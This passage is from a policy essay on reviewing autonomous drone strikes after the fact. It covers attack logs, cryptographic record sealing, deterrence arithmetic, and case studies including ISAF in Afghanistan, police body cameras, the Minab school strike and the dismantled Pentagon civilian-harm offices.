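An army can close part of the gap by accounting for every drone it uses. The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion* (2026) says that the battalion's personnel record and analyse all flights, assets and ammunition. Across the Ukrainian forces, a Delta module called Mission Control has replaced two paper forms on drone missions. If a unit launches 48 drones and returns 40 videos, it has to explain the eight that are missing. It can blame jamming for all eight, often truthfully, so a commander would learn more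 by comparing units on the same stretch of front and visiting any that lose far more drones without video than their neighbours.

The rewards could also change. A capture already earns ten times as many points as a kill, so the scheme can reward restraint when someone films it. An army could likewise give credit for a complete record of an attack, whatever the drone hit. Crews might still hide a strike on a bus for fear of punishment, but they would no longer lose points by uploading misses and doubtful cases.

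### What a useful log contains

Video of a burning vehicle can show that something went wrong, but rarely why. To learn why, a reviewer needs a log of the steps that led the drone to attack.

| Log entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Settings: target profile, minimum score, permitted area, protected sites | Whether the crew loaded the commander's limits correctly |
| Sensor input: the images and readings behind the attack | What the object looked like, whatever the software called it |
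| Classification and confidence, including rejected labels | How close the software came to a different answer |
| What the operator's screen displayed, and each command with the operator's identity | Whether a person saw the target and could have stopped the attack |
| Software version | Which other drones may have the same fault |
| Time and place, with the state of the link and of satellite navigation | Whether the attack was inside the limits, and whether to trust the position |

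Suppose a drone's software labels a bus a troop carrier with a score of 0.91, and the drone hits it. If the commander ordered a minimum score of 0.95 and the log shows a setting of 0.90, somebody loaded the wrong number. If he ordered 0.90, the crew followed his order, and the fault lies in the software or the order itself. If the operator's screen displayed a clear picture of a bus for 12 seconds before he approved the strike, his conduct needs explaining too. If the log omits the settings or what the screen displayed, the commander cannot tell these cases apart, and he might punish an operator for a software fault or reprogram a drone that worked properly.

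The *Vincennes* tapes did not fully record what people did at their displays. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) suggest a fuller record, which would include the video and data presented to the operator and a film of the console and the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon would work only with physical keys holding identity codes for the operator and the responsible commander.

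### Sealing a record before anyone disputes it

A detailed log is of little use as evidence if the unit can edit it before anyone else sees it. Arms control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann addressed this problem in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but permits remotely controlled ones. They proposed checking after an attack whether a person had ordered it, because inspectors could hardly prove that a weapon's software contained no autonomous mode.

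Their method depends on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. The proposal has six steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands he gave, and the identity codes of operator and commander.
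2. The part of the record just before and during the commands to select and attack the target becomes the official record of the attack. The state that owns the weapon keeps it.
3. A device at the console stores a hash of that record and the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection.
4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also logs when the weapon fired, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
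5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes into their own database.
6. If somebody later questions an attack, the organisation asks the state for the record, calculates its hash and compares the result with the one in the database.

If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it. If the command is timestamped before the firing, it could have caused the attack. If the weapon's box holds the console's hash, the weapon and the console were in contact at the time.

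A matching hash does not prove that the record was true when the glass box sealed it. If spoofed signals gave the weapon a false position, the box seals that false position. Proving who gave the command is also difficult, as Gubrud and Altmann concede, because one officer could lend another his key. Film of an operator's hands may show that he pressed the button, but it can't show whether he thought about the target first. An attack by a weapon without a glass box leaves no hash, so Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon.

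Two details of the plan also need work. A thief who stole the database would learn how many attacks there had been and when, because each hash comes with a time, though Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only "strings of gibberish". They also want a state to be able to reveal selected parts of a record. The state would have to hash the parts separately, because with a single hash for the whole record, inspectors would need all of it to check any part. Neither problem seems to rule out the plan, which Gubrud and Altmann present as a conceptual sketch.

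The larger difficulty is that no treaty organisation exists to hold the hashes. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls the difficulty of verifying how autonomous systems are used a major impediment to restrictions. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) replied that secure records can help prove human control. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by Gubrud and Altmann, argues that such records, combined with routine inspections and states' own intelligence, should be enough to deter cheating. This argument assumes that states will let inspectors in. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

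An army could use the same method internally without waiting for a treaty. In the 40-drone case, the unit's control system could send a hash of each attack's log to an inspector outside the unit as soon as the attack ended. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long, so it can be sent over a link far too poor for video. If the crew changed "bus" to "troop carrier" in the log that afternoon, the log would no longer match the hash. Because these drones attack without a separate human command, their log would have to record the software's decision and the settings behind it, instead of the command recorded in the log Gubrud and Altmann describe.

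### Attacks that leave no log

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory. Sending a hash of the log first does not help, because nobody can rebuild the log from it. The drone would have to send the useful data before impact, such as one still image, the label, the score and its position. Otherwise the unit needs a second drone to film the attack, which doubles the number of aircraft and still does not explain the first one's decision. The drones that fail to explode may leave the fullest records, but the enemy may read them, as at Zaporizhzhia.

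Jamming can block even a single image, so machine records are likely to be missing for the same attacks that humans could not watch or stop.

Partial records can still help against a fault that all the drones share. Suppose usable logs arrive for half of the attacks and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the breaches in them, so that each breach has a 0.4 probability of being detected. With daily reports, the commander can expect about eight breaches before a halt, compared with 36 if he relies on crews who report one breach in 31. Logs from every attack would only reduce the total to about seven.

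This calculation assumes that breaches are as common in the logged attacks as in the unlogged ones. If jamming or spoofing causes the breaches, the logs that arrive may show none even though breaches occurred in the attacks with missing logs. The commander should therefore also monitor the share of attacks with no log. If it jumps from 20 to 60 per cent in a day, he has good reason to pause the drones even if no report shows a breach.

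Even a sealed and complete log will not show people inside a building if the cameras missed them. The classifier's mistakes are easier to uncover, as long as the log includes the images. A commander who counts labels will find 48 military vehicles in 48 attacks, even if ten of the vehicles were buses, because the drones attacked only what their software had labelled military. A person who looks at the images without seeing the labels might find the buses, and so might different recognition software trained on different images. Running the same software again would mostly give the same answers.

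Finally, the force whose conduct is in question usually holds the data. Fogarty worked for Central Command, the headquarters above the task force he was investigating, and the published version of his report has many deletions. His team asked Iran for the flight recorder and the wreckage through diplomatic channels, but had to work without them. Yet the navy's tapes contradicted its crew's accounts, and the Pentagon published the result. A force can therefore produce honest evidence against itself, at least when 290 people have died and the case has drawn worldwide attention. But if a drone destroys a farmer's lorry, nobody outside the army may know about it, so a commander who wants the log of that attack to survive needs somebody outside the unit to hold a copy before any complaint arrives.

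### When software writes the report

An army that records thousands of strikes a day will be tempted to let software draft the reports. Software can fill in times and positions without the copying errors of a tired soldier or the fear of punishment that might lead a soldier to misreport. But today's language models sometimes add details that aren't in their source material or omit important ones. A commander would have trouble spotting either error because the report would read as smoothly as the others.

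Someone outside the crew should therefore check a sample of these reports against both the logs and the original images, because a report can match the log and still repeat the classifier's mistake. The check is easier if each statement in the report links to its log entry, and if the draft distinguishes "the software labelled this a troop carrier" from "this was a troop carrier". An officer's signature adds little if he has read only the draft.

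## Does review after the fact change later conduct?

An accurate report of a breach enforces a limit only if it changes what people or weapons do afterwards. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem in government, where officials delegate work to others they cannot always watch.

### Delegation and monitoring

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, applied this idea to armies in *Armed Servants* (2003). Elected leaders delegate the fighting to soldiers, who know more than the leaders do about what happens in the field. A soldier can "work", doing what the leaders would want if they knew everything he knows, or "shirk", following his own preferences instead. A general who bombs more heavily than his orders allow is shirking in this sense. Feaver argued that the choice depends on how far the soldier's preferences differ from the leaders', how likely the leaders are to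 notice shirking, and whether he expects them to punish it. Leaders may notice and still do nothing, because punishing a popular general can hurt them politically. Feaver thought that American officers resisted civilian wishes more often in the 1990s partly because they doubted that President Clinton would punish them.

A distant commander and a drone crew have a similar relationship, lower down the hierarchy. A crew that shares his wish to spare farmers will mostly keep to his limits even if nobody checks. Monitoring matters when the crew would gain from a breach, for example if a looser target profile keeps more enemy lorries away from their own trenches.

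The commander can look for breaches himself or wait for somebody to complain. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) compares these methods as ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. It calls routine inspection of a sample of an agency's work a "police patrol". A "fire alarm" is a set of rules that lets citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy. The article argues that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because other people do most of the searching and politicians spend time only on cases that somebody cares about.

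Fire-alarm oversight depends on people who can report harm. A farmer whose lorry has been destroyed in the drones' square would have to survive, find out whose drone it was, and reach an officer willing to believe him. The commander would therefore need more patrols, or routine checks, than Congress does, and someone outside the crew would have to carry them out.

### When does punishment deter?

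Economists describe deterrence with a simple condition. A person who gains B from a breach will comply if

p × C > B

where p is the chance of punishment and C is what the punishment would cost him. For a drone crew, p is the product of three probabilities: that a review detects the breach, that it attributes the breach to a particular person, and that somebody then punishes that person. With a detection probability of 0.5, attribution of 0.5 and punishment of 0.2, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. The penalty must then cost more than 20 times what the person gains. Repeated breaches do not change this ratio, because each one brings another gain as well as another 5 per cent risk.

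A penalty 20 times as large as the gain from a breach may be enough to deter carelessness. If an operator saves ten minutes by not updating the list of protected sites, the penalty only has to be worse than losing 200 minutes, so a reprimand might do. But if a crew believes the breach is keeping them alive, the penalty would have to be 20 times worse than being overrun, and few armies have one that severe.

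Autonomy can make attribution less likely. Suppose a drone hits a lorry that its software labelled as military. The engineers may have trained the classifier on poor images, and an official may have approved it too quickly. One operator may have set the minimum score, another may have launched the drone, and the commander may have drawn the square too close to a village. Each of them can truthfully point to someone else's part in the error. If the probability of attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1, p falls to 0.01 and the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain.

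Good logs can have the opposite effect, since they record who loaded which setting. But even if logs made detection and attribution certain, the penalty would still have to be more than five times the gain at a punishment rate of 0.2. An auditor who examines only ten of the day's 48 attacks and recognises half of the breaches in them detects about one breach in ten. With the original figures for attribution and punishment, the required penalty is then about 96 times the gain.

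Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for a better chance of being caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the sentence. Under the formula, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible penalty deters as much as a 10 per cent chance of a penalty a tenth as bad, but people apparently don't respond to the two equally. A harsher penalty also gives the crew more reason to leave things out of their report. If doubling the penalty halves the chance of detection, p × C is unchanged and the commander knows less.

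### Afghanistan after 2008

The strongest evidence that tracking harm can reduce it comes from the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, known as ISAF. On 22 August 2008, an American-led operation struck the village of Azizabad. The UN concluded that about 90 civilians had died, while the US military at first acknowledged only a handful. ISAF set up a cell to track civilian casualties that year, and its commander, General David McKiernan, directed troops in September to use force more carefully. His successor, General Stanley McChrystal, tightened the rules in July 2009, allowing air strikes on residential compounds only under narrow conditions and urging troops to consider withdrawing rather than bombing a house that might contain civilians.

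The UN mission in Afghanistan published these counts of civilian deaths in its annual reports:

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian deaths | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |
| Caused by Afghan and international forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Caused by their air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |

Civilian deaths caused by Afghan and international forces fell by 47 per cent in two years, and those from air strikes fell by 69 per cent. Over the same period, ISAF grew from about 50,000 troops to about 130,000, and total civilian deaths in the war rose.

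Sarah Sewall, a Harvard scholar, and Larry Lewis, a military analyst, examined how American forces had caused and reduced civilian casualties in their *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010). They concluded that units could lower these casualties without becoming less effective, and that a leading cause was mistaking civilians for fighters. Lewis's later review, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), describes how analysts studied incidents, commanders revised their guidance, and units changed how they trained before deploying.

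Other factors may have contributed to the decline. The extra troops may have helped, because small, outnumbered units had often called in emergency air strikes to save themselves. President Hamid Karzai publicly condemned one strike after another, so McChrystal might have issued his directive even without a tracking cell. And 2008 was an unusually bad year, so some decline was likely anyway. A drop in bombing is a weaker explanation, because coalition aircraft released roughly 5,000 weapons in both 2008 and 2010, by the US Air Force's figures. Each weapon therefore killed far fewer civilians on average in 2010.

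The tracking cell and the directives arrived almost together, so no comparison can separate their effects. The fall in casualties is good evidence that a headquarters can reduce harm if it both counts casualties and changes its rules, but weak evidence that counting alone has much effect. It also provides very little evidence about deterrence, since ISAF seldom punished anyone. In September 2009, two months after McChrystal's directive, a German colonel had American jets bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz. The UN counted 74 civilian deaths. German prosecutors closed their case against him the next year, and he was later promoted to general.

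The improvement did not last. ISAF's mission ended in 2014, and the United States loosened its rules for air strikes in 2017. The UN counted 700 civilian deaths from air strikes in 2019, more than in 2008, although the Afghan air force caused some of them.

ISAF's corrections relied on people, who could read a directive and apply it to a house they had never seen. An army could change the settings of 40 drones in an afternoon and be sure that every drone had the new ones. But it would first have to translate an instruction like "consider withdrawing" into conditions a drone can measure.

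### Police body cameras

Police departments have tested more rigorously whether people behave better when a camera records them. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock ran one of the largest trials with the police in Washington, DC, and reported it in *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017). They randomly assigned about half of 2,224 officers to wear cameras and followed both groups for at least seven months. They found no statistically detectable effect on how often officers used force or how many civilians complained.

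An earlier trial in Rialto, a small Californian city, had raised high hopes. Officers there used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them, but the department had only 54 front-line officers. Later reviews fall between the two results:

- Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, pooled 30 studies. They found no consistent effect on the use of force, though civilians may complain less.
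- Williams, Weil and colleagues (2021), in *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing*, estimated that cameras reduce complaints by 17 per cent and the use of force by nearly 10 per cent, though individual trials gave mixed results.

The Washington result has several possible explanations. Officers with and without cameras often worked side by side, so the cameras may have influenced both groups. Bystanders were already filming the police with their phones. Supervisors do not watch most of the footage unless somebody complains, so a camera may add little to the chance of detection. In the deterrence condition, recording an incident raises p only if somebody watches the recording and is willing to act on it.

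Control over the camera may also matter. Barak Ariel and colleagues (2016) found that, compared with officers without cameras, officers who followed a rule to keep recording used force 37 per cent less, and those who chose when to record used it 71 per cent more. The researchers did not assign officers at random to follow the rule, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The finding is still a reason not to let a drone crew decide which attacks to log.

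Police officers face complainants who know their names, defence lawyers who can demand their footage, and nearby courts. Most drone crews face none of these, so a recording would probably deter them less. But an army can order its crews to change their procedures at once, and a drone's log can record settings and identities that a body camera never captures. The trials therefore give reason not to assume that a record will improve conduct, but they cannot measure how much a drone's log would deter its crew.

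### How Israeli investigations ended

In 2025 Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, counted the outcomes of Israeli military investigations into alleged wrongdoing or civilian harm in Gaza and the West Bank. It found 52 cases in English-language news between October 2023 and the end of June 2025 that the army said it had investigated or would investigate. One led to a prison sentence, and the army found violations in five others. It closed seven without finding fault. The other 39 were still under review or had no reported outcome.

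The charity reported that 46 of the 52 cases, or 88 per cent, had stalled or ended without a finding of fault. However, the army found violations in six of the 13 cases with a reported outcome. The larger problem was the 39 cases without one. Some were recent, and a case can reopen, as the one on the ambush of ambulances at Rafah did when it became a criminal investigation in August 2026. But a possible penalty years later probably has little influence on how carefully a soldier checks a target.

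The Israeli military answered that it examines every report or complaint of misconduct, whatever its source. It refers some incidents to a fact-finding body under the general staff, and military police open criminal investigations where the evidence justifies them. The count relied on press reports, so it may have missed unpublicized disciplinary cases. It also missed incidents that the army never promised to investigate. If the 52 cases were typical, a known allegation had about a 2 per cent chance of leading to prison within the period, but nobody knows how many of the allegations were true.

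### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. NDTV's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The strike is a demanding test of review because the error was grave and there was plenty of evidence, although the weapon was not autonomous, since people choose the coordinates a Tomahawk flies to.

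American intelligence had for years listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, new walls separated the school from the base, and satellite pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database. Before the war, staff finalised targets in a hurry, and American forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

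Accounts differ on the software's role. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East, relied too much on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no available reporting shows an AI system decided on its own to attack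 a school.

The review began quickly and then slowed down. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been struck. Within about a week, evidence was emerging that outdated intelligence was partly to blame, according to sources quoted by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. Independent investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April. An official said the review then took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which required further investigation.

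That is a reasonable ground for some delay, because an inquiry that stopped at the officer who entered the coordinates would leave the database uncorrected. Later reports fit this explanation less well. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article from October, says the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. No release was reported in the weeks after the elections.

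The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of its completion. But the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as unfinished.

The army can act on a report it keeps secret. CENTCOM could correct its database or discipline an officer without announcing it. But other commands that use similar databases may not learn what went wrong, and outsiders cannot check whether CENTCOM made the correction. Officers elsewhere also see no penalty, so any deterrent effect is small.

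The Minab strike shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility even without an autonomous weapon. An analyst recorded the change in the wrong system, others failed to update the classification, targeting staff accepted it, and senior officials set the pace. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) denies that this was a "blameless mistake" and calls for prosecutions where appropriate, though it notes that a war crime requires deliberate or reckless conduct. A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the UN Human Rights Council and saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according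 to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

American reviews have led to punishment before. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* reports that 16 members of the military received administrative punishments. The article, from an outlet critical of the war, contrasts this with a strike on 1 September 2026 that killed five civilians in and around a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. Vice President JD Vance said the government would investigate, but Truthout found no sign of a continuing inquiry.

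### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon built an institution to learn from mistaken strikes in the wars in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Military Times' *A center of excellence for preventing civilian harm is coming* (2022) reports that two reviews in late 2021 found that CENTCOM had carried out strikes without good intelligence from the ground, and that the whole department lacked solid policies on civilian harm. The Pentagon responded in August 2022 with an action plan and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The plan called for about 150 staff at first and a central store of strike data, so that analysts could compare cases across commands. The centre was to be fully operational in the 2025 fiscal year.

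Hegseth's Pentagon began dismantling the programme that same year. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, dates its end to 2025, months before the war with Iran. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, but the work stopped without Congress's agreement. The Pentagon's inspector general found that meetings had ceased, staff had left or moved and some funding had halted, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026) reports the inspector general's warning that the department might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a House committee that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian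 harm.

Published staff figures differ, partly because they cover different offices:

| Office | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists across the Pentagon and its commands, according to NPR | more than 150 | about two dozen |
| The same mission, according to Bloomberg's sources | not given | fewer than 20 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| CENTCOM's team | 10 | 1 |

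The centre's figures come from The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept and adds that the remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents like Minab. The original article, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Losing the database may do more lasting damage than losing staff, because the department can hire people again, but an analyst who cannot look up earlier strikes cannot tell whether an outdated map caused one error or many.

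No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg's sources said such a review was not mandatory but could have reduced the risk. It is uncertain whether a full team would have caught the error, because the staff might have had time to examine only a fraction of 1,000 targets. But a specialist who looked at recent satellite pictures of the site would probably have seen the football pitch.

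Hegseth overruled senior officers who wanted to keep the civilian-protection programme, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. Megan Rose told NPR that the Pentagon had polled the commanders on three options: cutting staff by 65 per cent, keeping one small office near the Pentagon, or abolishing the programme (Fadel and Bowman, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). She said that all of them opposed the cuts and that they found the programme helped them do their jobs. In Feaver's theory, civilian leaders usually impose monitoring on soldiers who would rather avoid it, but here a civilian leader removed most of the monitors that the officers had asked to keep. Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict fighting troops.

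By late August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the staff, to about 70 specialists, though Hegseth had not approved it. In October CENTCOM held a symposium on reducing civilian harm at its Tampa headquarters. But about ten months into the war, Truthout reported that CENTCOM's own team still had only one person. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, had told Congress in May of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties. If each took two weeks to review, one person would need 72 weeks to get through 36 of them. CENTCOM can appoint other officers to investigate, as it did for Minab, but they might not have the specialists' training or see how the cases compare.

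The Pentagon still counts at least some of the civilians killed in its operations. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports the Pentagon's official figure for 2025, which leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. But an engineer can't learn from an annual total why any of the 153 died.

### From a finding to a changed weapon

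Before a review can correct a weapon, somebody must trace the breach to a faulty classifier, a wrong setting or a bad order. The finding must then reach someone with the authority to correct the problem. A commander can withdraw permission to fly, and a crew can change a minimum score, but usually only the manufacturer can retrain the classifier. Engineers then have to test the change. The American autonomy directive requires new tests after changes to a fielded system, to check that the changes have not weakened its safety features. Finally, the change must reach every drone of that type, including those in storage, and somebody must confirm that the breaches have stopped.

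These steps take very different amounts of time. An order to ground the drones can take effect within hours and a new setting perhaps within a day, while a software change may take weeks. A well-documented example comes from the Patriot air defence system in the 1991 Gulf War. Its clock accumulated a tiny error the longer it ran, so that the radar eventually looked for incoming missiles in the wrong place. The US General Accounting Office set out the sequence in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992):

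- On 11 February, the army's Patriot office received Israeli data that revealed the problem.
- On 16 February, it released corrected software.
- On 21 February, it warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how long that was.
- On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.
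- On 26 February, the corrected software reached Dhahran.

Restarting the computer would have cleared the error in about a minute. The engineers found the cause and wrote a repair in five days, and delivering it took another ten. The fault made the Patriot miss a real target rather than hit a wrong one, but the same delay would matter for a restraint limit. At 0.2 breaches an hour, the 40 drones would commit 72 breaches in 15 days if they kept flying until new software arrived. The commander should therefore ground them until the repair arrives, even though this gives up any military value they have in the meantime.

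Withdrawing permission can also go wrong. In Scharre's account of the American jet that a Patriot shot down in 2003, the crew had put its launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The precaution therefore ended when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready".

No army appears to have published a case of altering or withdrawing an autonomous weapon because of a review of its attacks, though such corrections may have been kept secret. The Pentagon added material on civilian harm to its targeting doctrine in April 2026, a few weeks after Minab. But a Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a years-long process, and NDTV notes that it is unclear whether the new material reflects lessons from Iran.

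The closest recent example is Maven, software that helps people choose targets. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One unnamed person told Bloomberg, as Zee News reports, that the new functions had already identified some anomalies. If so, a single strike led to a change that may protect people wherever the system is used, while the official report was still unpublished. But nobody has said whether a flag stops a target from going forward until a person resolves it. If staff can dismiss the new flags as easily as they reportedly ignored the old alerts, the next hurried target list may go through the same way.
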